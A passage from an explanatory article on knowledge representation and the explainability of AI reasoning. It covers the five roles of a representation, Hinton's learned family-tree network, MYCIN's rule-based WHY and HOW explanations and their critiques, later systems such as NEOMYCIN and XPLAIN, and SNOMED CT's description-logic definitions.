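# Knowledge representation and the explainability of AI reasoning

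## What a knowledge representation does and what an explanation needs

A knowledge representation is a structure inside a reasoning system that stands for things in the world and from which the system draws conclusions about them. It can be, for example, an if-then rule about infections, a definition in formal logic, a proof, a list of numbers inside a neural network, or a sentence. Knowledge representation is also the field of artificial intelligence that studies how to put what people know into a form a program can use. A system's reasoning is explainable if people can find out why it reached a conclusion. An explanation has to come from the things the reasoning used, or from a translation of them. If a program diagnosed meningitis by applying four rules, someone can print the rules, but if it multiplied a few billion numbers, printing them would not help anyone understand the diagnosis.

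For decades, researchers mostly wrote representations by hand. Most AI systems in wide use today learn theirs in training, and nobody decides in advance what each number in them will mean. Early builders of expert systems could treat explanation as a matter of good design, but it has become a research problem of its own, mainly because of this change.

### Five roles

By the early 1990s the field had many competing techniques and long-running quarrels about which was best, but few people had said what a representation is. In *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) argued that a representation plays five roles at once, and that these roles make different and sometimes conflicting demands on it.

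The most basic role of a knowledge representation is to be a surrogate, or stand-in, for the thing itself. A program that plans how to assemble a bicycle cannot contain wheels and sprockets, so it works on representations of them. For any surrogate, we can ask what it stands for and how close it is to the original, that is, which properties it keeps and which it drops.

A representation differs from a mere data structure because it is linked to something in the world. In a network of family relations, for example, each person is a node, and a link runs from each parent to each of their children. A graph can contain any cycle, but a graph that represents a family can't contain a cycle of parent links, because nobody can be their own ancestor.

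No surrogate for a natural object is perfect, since only the object itself would be. Davis and colleagues concluded from this that a system that reasons broadly enough about the natural world will eventually be wrong, however carefully it reasons. Sound inference guarantees only that the inference did not introduce the error. Suppose a system holds the general statement that a mother's husband is the father of her children, and two facts, that Victoria is Colin's mother and that James is Victoria's husband. The system can validly deduce that James is Colin's father, but this conclusion is false if Colin is the child of an earlier marriage.

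The argument has a small gap. Leaving things out does not by itself make a conclusion false. Sound inference reaches a false conclusion only if a premise is false, like the one about mothers' husbands, which was simplified until it was no longer true. But general statements about people, diseases or weather nearly always have exceptions that nobody wrote down, so the argument's conclusion seems right for broad reasoning about the natural world. Davis and colleagues allowed that a well-chosen representation might remove the error for one specific task, and they exempted mathematical objects, which a machine can represent exactly. They also concluded that if some error is unavoidable, the errors of an inference method that sometimes goes wrong should be weighed against its benefits, such as speed.

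Every surrogate omits something, so choosing one means choosing what to notice, which is the role of a set of ontological commitments. For example, an engineer can treat an electronic circuit as a set of connected components, with signals passing instantly between them. If the engineer considers the electrodynamics instead, signals take time to travel, and a resistor is no longer a single box with an input and an output but an extended medium with a wave moving through it. The component view is less accurate but far more useful for most purposes. MIT's *What Is A Knowledge Representation?*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, states that more fidelity is not automatically better.

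A knowledge representation's commitments build up in layers. INTERNIST, an early program for medical diagnosis, used frames, which describe typical cases, so it already treated medicine in terms of prototypes. Its builders then chose diseases as the prototypes and sorted them by organ system, such as liver or kidney. Finally, they had to decide what counts as a disease, and Davis and colleagues named alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as cases where this was debated in medicine. These commitments limit any later explanation, because a system can cite only what its representation can express. For example, an explanation of a fault in terms of ideal components and connections cannot mention a signal that arrived late.

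A representation is also a partial theory of intelligent reasoning. It determines which inferences a system may draw (the sanctioned ones) and may also encourage some of them (the recommended ones). Classical logic sanctions all sound inferences and recommends none, so the user has to decide which to draw. From a statement A, for example, it permits "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on without end, though none of these valid conclusions is worth drawing. Frames do recommend inferences. They encourage matching a new situation against a stereotype, such as a child's birthday party, and permit the unsound guesses that come with it.

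Davis and colleagues showed that logically equivalent sentences can differ in the guidance they give a reader. The rule "if X₁ and X₂ and X₃, then X₄" is equivalent to "not X₁, or not X₂, or X₄, or not X₃", so both permit the same conclusions. But a reader of the if-then version sees three preconditions and a result, which hints at how to establish X₄. The version with "or" loses that hint. The if-then version is therefore much more useful for explaining a conclusion, though a test of logical equivalence would not distinguish the two.

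In the 1970s, the logician and AI researcher Patrick Hayes argued that most of the theory of frames was just a new syntax for first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and relations. Davis and colleagues replied that this is true only if a representation is nothing more than a language with a theory of what its sentences mean. Hayes had set aside what a representation leads people to notice and how a machine computes with it, treating these as questions of another kind. Davis and colleagues counted both as questions about representation, and their broader notion is the better one for explanation.

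A knowledge representation also serves as a medium for efficient computation, because a machine must compute with it. A machine can use a collection of rules faster, for example, if an index links each goal to the rules that could establish it. Designers have sometimes made the mistake of ignoring speed, and sometimes of guaranteeing it by restricting the language so much that people could not express what they needed to.

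The remaining role of a representation is as a medium of human expression, which people use to tell machines and each other about the world. Davis and colleagues insisted on judging a representation by how easily people can do this, so a language that makes it possible only in principle is inadequate. In a footnote, they looked ahead to machines that invent their own representations from their experience of the world. If those representations became incomprehensible to people, they wrote, the machines could neither tell us what they know nor explain their conclusions.

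### One family in symbols and in numbers

A small representation of roughly that kind already existed. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, had trained a neural network on the family relationships in two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) give 104 facts in all, if a person's aunts count as one fact and their uncles as another.

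In symbols, part of one of these facts looks like this:

aunt(Jennifer, Colin)

It says that Jennifer is an aunt of Colin. This is a symbolic representation, a discrete expression whose parts have stated meanings: two names and a relation. General knowledge fits the same notation. The clause

aunt(A, B) ← sister(A, C), father(C, B)

means that A is an aunt of B if A is the sister of some C who is the father of B. Jennifer qualifies because her brother James is Colin's father. (Colin's other aunt, Margaret, is the wife of his uncle Arthur and needs another clause.) To ask why the system calls Jennifer an aunt is to ask for the clause and the two facts that satisfied it.

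Hinton's network contains nothing of the sort. It consists of units, simple elements that each hold a number between 0 and 1, in five layers. The bottom layer has 24 units for the people and 12 for the relations. To ask who Colin's aunts are, the experimenter sets the unit for Colin and the unit for "has aunt" to 1 and leaves the other 34 at 0. Each unit further up then adds up the outputs of the units below it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

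xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ and yⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−xⱼ))

Here yᵢ is the output of a lower unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on its connection to unit j, and xⱼ is the total input to j. The 24 person units feed a group of six units, and the 12 relation units feed another six. Both groups feed a middle layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986, in *Nature*) describes the same network and shows its output for this question, with the units for both of Colin's aunts active.

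At the bottom of the network, every person has a separate unit, so Colin is exactly as similar to his sister Charlotte as to an Italian grandfather. The person units feed into just six units, so the rest of the network receives only six numbers about Colin. Because his is the only active person unit, those numbers depend only on the six weights that lead out of it.

Hinton started the weights at small random values and ran through 100 of the 104 facts 1,500 times. After each run, the training procedure, back-propagation, calculated whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the total error at the outputs, then moved the weight in the direction that reduced the error. The result is a learned representation, a pattern of numbers that a system develops through training and whose meaning nobody assigned.

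Hinton then drew a diagram of the weights. It showed that one of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another responded to a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. No training fact mentions a generation or a branch, but these properties make the facts easier to store because, for instance, a husband and wife belong to the same generation. Most of the units did not respond to nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart got very similar codes, and what the network learned about one tree tended to carry over to the other.

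None of the six units encodes a person's sex, which is surprising in a network about aunts and uncles. Hinton's explanation is that the sex of the person asked about is redundant. The word "aunt" already makes the answer to "who is Colin's aunt?" a woman, whatever Colin's sex, and one of the six units for relations did encode the sex of the answer. Including "spouse" among the relations would have increased the pressure to encode the sex of the person asked about. So the network has something like ontological commitments, in that it keeps some distinctions and ignores others, but they came from the questions in the training data rather than from a designer.

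Hinton ran the experiment twice from different random weights, and the network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three of four in the other. That suggests it had learned real structure in the families, though eight test answers are few. His interpretation of the units is less secure. He described what only three of the six stood for. He had also made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking every weight a little after each change, so that only the useful ones stayed large. He did not test his interpretation by intervening on the units, for example by forcing the generation unit to another value to see whether the answers moved up or down the tree.

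Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that activity in the unit means "old". Each unit then divides the 24 people into two sets, and a unit is good if its division helps to express the regularities of the family. This avoids what he called awkward questions about whether the network really understands what "old" means. It also makes clear that Hinton supplied the word "generation" because it fitted the list.

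Programs can also learn symbolic expressions from examples, and a person can read the results. Quinlan (1990) showed this in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, using the same two families. His program FOIL searches for clauses like the one about aunts, adding one condition at a time and preferring conditions that keep many true cases and exclude many false ones. Given 100 of the 104 facts and tested on the other four in 20 random trials, it got 78 of 80 test cases right. Quinlan compared this with the network's 7 of 8, but the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more accurate, since a learner with FOIL's error rate would also miss at least one case in eight about 18 percent of the time. The real difference from Hinton's six units is that the relation names in FOIL's clauses had their meanings before the search began.

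*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges representations along a spectrum from the internal states of neural networks to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings. Many systems fall between these ends, where the paper places graphs and natural language. Representations closer to the symbolic end make a system easier for people to inspect and instruct, but they often have to be written by hand.

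### Neurons, activations and features

Modern networks are much larger than Hinton's, but the same terms apply. A neuron is one of the network's units. An activation is the number a neuron computes while the network processes an input, or the list of these numbers for a whole layer. Weights stay fixed after training but activations change with every input, so researchers look at activations to study what a language model represents as it processes a particular sentence.

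A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In Hinton's network a feature and a neuron could coincide: generation had a unit more or less to itself. In larger networks single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, gives this as the reason why researchers have moved on to other units of analysis. The usual alternative is a direction in the space of activations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the idea as a formula:

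a(x) = f₁(x) φ₁ + f₂(x) φ₂ + …

Here a(x) is the layer's list of activations for the input x, each φ is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is a number measuring how strongly that feature is present.

For example, suppose that in a layer of two neurons, one feature has the direction (1, 1) and another has the direction (1, −1). If an input contains the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 2, the neurons' activations are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 − 2 = 1. Neither activation equals the strength of either feature. Someone who watched only the first neuron would see its activation rise with both features and might conclude that it had no clear meaning. But anyone who knows the directions can recover both strengths, since half the sum of the two activations is 3 and half their difference is 2.

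In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. That the formula describes the network is also a hypothesis, which may hold for some properties and fail for others. Whether lists of numbers can also hold the structure of a sentence or a formula, such as who did what to whom, is a separate and older dispute. Researchers also disagree about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it may refer to a single neuron, a direction, or a component of a circuit (a small subnetwork that produces some behaviour), and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

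Researchers in this area often use probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. An intervention is a stricter test, in which researchers change a representation to see whether the system's behaviour changes as they predicted. Nobody tested Hinton's interpretation of the generation unit this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes this test in its idea of a feature: if a direction corresponds to a concept, strengthening or suppressing it should alter the behaviour that goes with the concept.

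Even a feature that passes may not match the word people give it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and that researchers who look for human concepts in a network are inclined to find them. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit, which became known as the sentiment neuron, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call what it tracks "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human notion in ways nobody has yet worked out. They want new words for machine concepts in general, and to demonstrate this they trained a few into a language model's vocabulary without changing its other weights.

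This bears on the 1993 footnote. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language is enough because a long description can stand in for any missing word. They grant that such a description may be possible, but answer that it would be too cumbersome to think with, as if we had to describe a house each time because we had no word for it. If they are right, an incomprehensible representation is often one that is very laborious to put into words. Davis and colleagues had framed the matter the same way when they asked how easy a language is to use. Hewitt and colleagues don't expect the labour to shrink as models improve, because they think a system that surpasses people at a task is likely to have concepts that people lack.

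Chess offers some evidence that people can acquire such concepts. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned by itself to play chess far better than any human. They used example positions to teach these concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and all four solved such positions better after the lessons. The study is small, and its participants were about as well prepared to learn the concepts as any human could be. Learning one of AlphaZero's concepts is also not the same as knowing why it made a given move.

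### Four things that "explainable" can mean

People who call a system explainable may have any of four properties in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

They may mean that its reasoning is inspectable, so that a person can examine the steps or internal states and understand them. Being able to examine them is not enough. Anyone with a copy of Hinton's network can print every weight and redo every multiplication by hand, and still not understand how the network works out who someone's aunt is. Hewitt and colleagues make the same observation about modern networks, where researchers can see the complete computation but nobody regards that as understanding.

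They may mean that the system, or somebody speaking for it, gives a faithful account, one that reports what produced the conclusion. Suppose someone asks why the network named Jennifer as Colin's aunt and is told that she is his father's sister. The reply is true and clear, but it is a bad description of the network, in which nobody has found a step that looks up a father and then his sister. The same reply would be faithful if it came from a program that had applied the clause about sisters and fathers. Somebody therefore has to compare an explanation with the mechanism to tell whether it is faithful, because the wording can be the same in both cases.

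Or they may want a justification, the reason a rule or premise is right. The system that inferred that James was Colin's father could show an exact record of every step and still have relied on a bad rule about mothers' husbands, because showing that a rule was used doesn't show that it is right. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s built from if-then rules, could answer the questions "why" and "how" by citing those rules, but a doctor may reasonably ask why anyone should believe them.

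Finally, an explanation is given to a particular person, and it fails if that person can't follow it, even if an expert could. This has become a legal matter in Europe. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) stated that the customer is entitled to learn, in a form she can understand, which of her personal data went into the decision and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

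The customer in that case had a further complaint. The information the company gave her, including a score, indicated very good credit, but the assessment that counted against her had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The information was easy to understand, but the Vienna court that referred the case did not read it as an account of the decision at all. If a company objects that a proper account would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The person who inspects the reasoning may therefore not be the person who receives the explanation.

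## MYCIN: medical if-then rules that could answer why and how

MYCIN was a computer program that advised doctors on which drugs to give for severe infections. A group at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s, first for blood infections and then for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to start treating these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence. In a typical consultation, the doctor answered 50 or 60 questions, and the program listed the organisms the treatment should cover and recommended drugs and doses.

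Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of production rules, if-then statements that a program can apply one at a time. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's own retrospective, counts 450 of them, plus about 1,000 facts in tables. Medical experts supplied the rules in English, and programmers translated them into LISP code. Every symbol in a rule therefore had a meaning that somebody had chosen, and the builders could use the same rules to explain the program's conclusions.

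### From a goal to a question

William van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 36 as a typical example. Lightly reworded, it reads:

If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.

Gram-negative describes how the organism reacts to a standard laboratory stain, and anaerobic means it grows without oxygen. In LISP, the first condition is (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG), where CNTXT stands for the organism the program is considering.

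MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working from a goal back to the facts needed to reach it. To identify an organism, for example, MYCIN looks up the rules for determining identity, including Rule 36, and checks their conditions. If it has no value yet for the organism's oxygen needs, finding one becomes a new goal with its own list of rules. If those rules don't produce a value, MYCIN asks the doctor, and if the doctor doesn't know, it ignores the rule that needed the answer.

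Few medical rules hold without exception, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each fact and conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A premise with several conditions is only as certain as the least certain of them, and a doubtful premise weakens the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the combined strength is

a + b × (1 − a)

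For strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, this gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first rule leaves the total 0.3 short of certainty, and the second closes 40 percent of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't change the result, and supporting evidence can never push the total above 1. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows a consultation in which a doctor suggested E. coli with a certainty of 0.3. Three rules then raised the figure to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

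MYCIN did not pursue a condition whose certainty stayed at or below 0.2, which spared the doctor questions about very weak leads. The experts sometimes chose numbers with this threshold in mind. For instance, two rules that each gave Streptococcus a certainty of 0.1 were not enough to put it on the list of suspected organisms, since their combined certainty was 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19.

A certainty factor is harder to interpret. The builders first tried to derive the numbers from probability theory, and *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that this justification was flawed. The experts had combined the strength of the evidence for an organism and the danger of leaving it untreated into a single number. The advice didn't suffer much, because small changes in the numbers made little difference to it. But a doctor who reads "0.8" in an explanation cannot tell whether the organism is likely,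 or is less likely but too dangerous to ignore.

### Climbing and descending the record

In another consultation that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN has asked 14 questions about an organism from a blood culture. It next asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN first states how it has interpreted this one-word question, then replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rest of Rule 37: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

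The doctor types WHY again to ask why the category matters. MYCIN answers that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and cites Rule 3, which compares the organism with the known members of its category. The doctor could keep asking WHY until reaching the main goal of the consultation.

HOW traces a conclusion back to its evidence. MYCIN numbers each fact in its answers, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The doctor then asks how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, and it replies "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

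Both commands rely on a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal, stored with the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded. If a rule needs a fact that MYCIN doesn't have, finding that fact becomes a new goal on a branch below the one the rule served. In this consultation, the goal of finding where the patient caught the infection is below the goal of finding the category, which is below the goal of finding the identity. WHY goes up one level and prints the rule that connects the two goals. HOW goes down a branch to the rules or answers that established a fact.

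This worked because the medical knowledge sat in separate rules with a regular form. The experts' rules used only about 60 basic functions, each with a template that recorded the role of each of its parts. These templates let MYCIN translate any rule into English and search the rules by content. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out Streptococcus, the program could find a rule that would have concluded Streptococcus, see that it required a round organism, and report that this condition was already false. The history tree alone could not have supplied that answer, because MYCIN had never tried the rule.

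MYCIN printed the same stored rules that it ran, so its answers were faithful about which rules it had used. Its explanations of how it chose and ran the rules had a weaker basis, because the explanation routines could not read the code of the rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that applied the rules. Programmers had written their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations could have been wrong.

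According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command called RULE to MYCIN, which displayed the current rule in LISP. The team realized at a weekly meeting that an English version would help doctors too. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, built the history tree and added HOW.

### Good advice, and what doctors asked for

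MYCIN's therapy advice was good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, reports a blinded test on ten patients with meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked difficult and varied cases from hospital records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Each case received ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, the treatment the patient had actually been given, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student.

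Eight specialists from other institutions wrote their own recommendation for each case and then rated the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a uniform format. Nobody had told them that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 percent, ranging from 42.5 to 62.5, and the student got 30. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while the student missed three.

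The test shows that MYCIN could match specialists on such cases, but gives little evidence that it was better than the best of them. MYCIN's prescriptions for only ten patients got 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the top Stanford specialist's got 50. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues did not test the explanations or whether doctors would want to use the program.

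Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* surveyed 146 physicians, who rated 15 possible requirements for such a program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time came second, at 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment averaged −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis averaged −0.45. These doctors would apparently accept a program that sometimes made mistakes, as long as it could explain its decisions.

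The sample was favourable, however. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41 percent of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors who replied. The statement they rated about explanation was also short and didn't specify what kind of explanation they would get. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs justify their advice in terms that are understandable and persuasive. That can be risky, because a persuasive explanation of bad advice may do more harm than no explanation.

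MYCIN never went into use on hospital wards, and work on its infectious-disease rules largely stopped in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that doctors did not want to type answers to dozens of questions, the necessary computers were expensive, and the program covered only a few kinds of infection. The builders admitted that they had been naive to expect doctors to adopt a program because it performed well.

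### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a member of the team, found another problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was supposed to use the existing explanations, but they were of little help to students. He explained why in a 1983 paper about what a rule contains. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that paper, uses this rule as an example: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

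MYCIN could quote the rule, but it contained nothing about why the rule was right. Clancey gives the reason as a chain of causes:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug is deposited in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change to the body → don't give tetracycline

The rule against giving children tetracycline exists because the drug stains their teeth, and a doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule. Stained teeth won't kill a child but the infection might, so the doctor may sometimes have to prescribe tetracycline anyway. Nobody could work out from the rule alone that the harm was cosmetic.

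It isn't obvious how much of the reasoning behind a rule a program should explain. Each step in the chain can be broken into smaller ones, and for the tetracycline rule these soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observed that most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already understand why nobody wants that. An explanation satisfies people if it connects to something they already understand, even if it is false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biological research had discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considered it a good way to remember the rule.

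He sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. **Support** is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth. **Structure** is the set of classifications that organize the rules, such as kinds of infection, or common and unusual causes of a disease. **Strategy** is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue first.

Another rule, which illustrates all of them, is that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, the cause may be E. coli or one of two other organisms. The support is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. The structure groups the three organisms as gram-negative rods and classes steroids among the causes of weakened defences. The strategy is to ask about weakened defences because they widen the range of organisms a doctor should consider. MYCIN stored the rule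 without any of this, and its knowledge base did not even contain an explicit statement that E. coli is a bacterium.

MYCIN did follow a strategy, though its builders had hidden it in the order of the rules' conditions. Rule 535 has five:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

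If all five hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but MYCIN checked them from first to last. It therefore established that the patient had meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. This is a sensible diagnostic plan, from the general to the specific. The fourth condition instead stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. Only the last condition is the medical evidence the rule is about.

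MYCIN could not distinguish these jobs because it stored all five conditions in the same form. If a doctor asked why it had looked into meningitis before bacteria, it could cite the rule but not the plan behind it. The order of the conditions provided much of the guidance about which inferences to make, which Davis and colleagues later called recommending inferences, but the English translation did not show that the order mattered.

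Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. In one consultation it asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, ear infections and burns. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. The true answer to "why did you ask about alcoholism before burns?" would have been that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

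MYCIN's builders came to agree with much of this criticism. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that they never published the rules for doctors and students because doing so would not have been a service. The rules left out many causal mechanisms, relied on an unstated strategy, and were not readable as text. Each rule was easy to read on its own, but 450 of them together did not make a readable account of how to diagnose an infection.

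### Putting the reasons back

To make MYCIN's hidden strategy explicit, Clancey rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which stored strategy separately from medical knowledge. Davis had already extended MYCIN to allow meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. If the patient had a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule made MYCIN apply the rules about one group of bacteria before those about another. But this meta-rule covered only that particular case and did not state the principle behind it, which was to consider common causes first.

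NEOMYCIN's meta-rules mention no diseases. One of them is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." To apply it to bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes in its medical classification, finds gram-negative rods and some others, and investigates them. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, describe how separating strategy from medical knowledge lets the program explain its strategy in general terms. A student can then learn an approach that also applies to other diseases.

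The reconstruction took many hours with the people who wrote the rules, because no one had written down what the conditions were for. The order of some meta-rules still implied unstated preferences, such as looking at alternative diagnoses on one level before moving down to their subtypes. Clancey also reported that none of the systems he compared, including NEOMYCIN, stored the support for its rules.

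Finished programs usually don't include the programmers' reasons for the code. William Swartout tried to preserve those reasons by recording them while a program was being made. His system, XPLAIN, dealt with digitalis, a heart drug whose dose needs careful adjustment. According to Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, an expert supplied medical knowledge to a "writer" program, which built the advice program and kept a trace of its decisions. The explanations drew on this trace and on the stored medical principles and facts.

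This ties a justification more firmly to the program than a comment that someone adds afterwards. If the system explains a step by citing a principle, the writer program used that principle to produce the step. The principle could still be medically wrong. The method also only works if a machine derives the program, so it could not recover the reasons for rules that people had written by hand, like MYCIN's.

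Wallis and Shortliffe encoded causes in the rules and adapted explanations to the user. In their prototype, one chain of rules leads from hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) to kidney stones. Each concept has separate scores for complexity and importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions a concept if its complexity is between the user's rating and two points above it, or if its importance is at least two points above the rating. It always includes the first and last concepts in the chain.

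| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Mentioned at level 3 | Mentioned at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Elevated cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes |
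| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes |

A user at level 3 learns that overactive glands raise the calcium in the blood and that this causes stones. A user at level 6 gets three more steps, and either can ask for further detail. The short version omits steps but still follows the program's chain of reasoning, so an explanation can be simple without being made up. The weak point was the scores, which the system's builders assigned by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe hoped that later programs would work them out.

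Their prototype could also explain some of its uncertainty, which MYCIN could not do because its certainty factors were bare numbers such as 0.8. If an unborn child's red blood cells are breaking down, a substance called bilirubin almost always rises in the fluid around the child. Inferring the breakdown from high bilirubin is less certain. When a user asked about this uncertainty, the program explained the mechanism and then listed other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury, which a doctor could check for.

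All of this work was based on the assumption that experts have reasons for their rules that a program could store. Clancey reconsidered what the explanation of a rule is in 1993, but his earlier paper already contained grounds for doubt. Physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often couldn't do it. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting conscious steps. In that case, the chain from tetracycline to stained teeth is better understood as an argument for the rule than as a missing piece of the doctor's reasoning. A program that stored the argument could use it to justify the rule to a student, but would mislead the student if it presented the argument as the way the program or the doctor had reached the decision.

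## SNOMED CT: medical terms defined in logic

SNOMED CT (Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine, Clinical Terms) is a collection of clinical concepts, such as diseases, procedures, organisms and parts of the body. Hospitals use it to record information about patients in a form that software can process. Each concept has a number, one or more names, and a full or partial definition in formal logic. SNOMED CT consists mostly of statements like "E. coli is a bacterium", which was not explicit in MYCIN's knowledge base. Programs use SNOMED CT to work out how concepts are related, for instance that every thrombotic stroke is a stroke, but it doesn't diagnose or recommend anything.

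This saves a lot of work, because a hospital that wants its software to show a warning for stroke patients can write one rule about strokes instead of listing every kind. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* names Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, among the organizations that use the terminology for such warnings. Kaiser also uses it to find groups of patients for clinical trials.

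SNOMED International, which maintains the terminology, has 54 members, which are government agencies or government-endorsed bodies. According to its *Members* page, it has also issued licences to more than 50,000 people and organizations. It publishes a new version every month, and the US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), lists the November 2026 version as current. HL7 Vietnam's *SNOMED CT in Vietnam* (2026) describes 77,393 translated concepts as roughly 22 percent of the whole, which implies a total of about 350,000.

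### Placing a concept by its definition

The definitions are in a description logic, a formal language for describing kinds of things and the relations between them. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, give appendicitis as an example:

Appendicitis ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃has-location.Appendix

The sign ≡ means "is the same as", ⊓ means "and", and ∃has-location.Appendix describes anything located in some appendix. So every case of appendicitis is an inflammation in an appendix, and every inflammation in an appendix is appendicitis. Many concepts have only a partial definition, written with ⊑, which means "is a kind of". For example, LeftHand ⊑ BodyPart ⊓ LeftLateral means that a left hand is a body part on the left side. This doesn't fully define a left hand, since a left foot is also a body part on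 the left side. Both kinds of statement are axioms, and a collection of axioms like SNOMED CT is an ontology.

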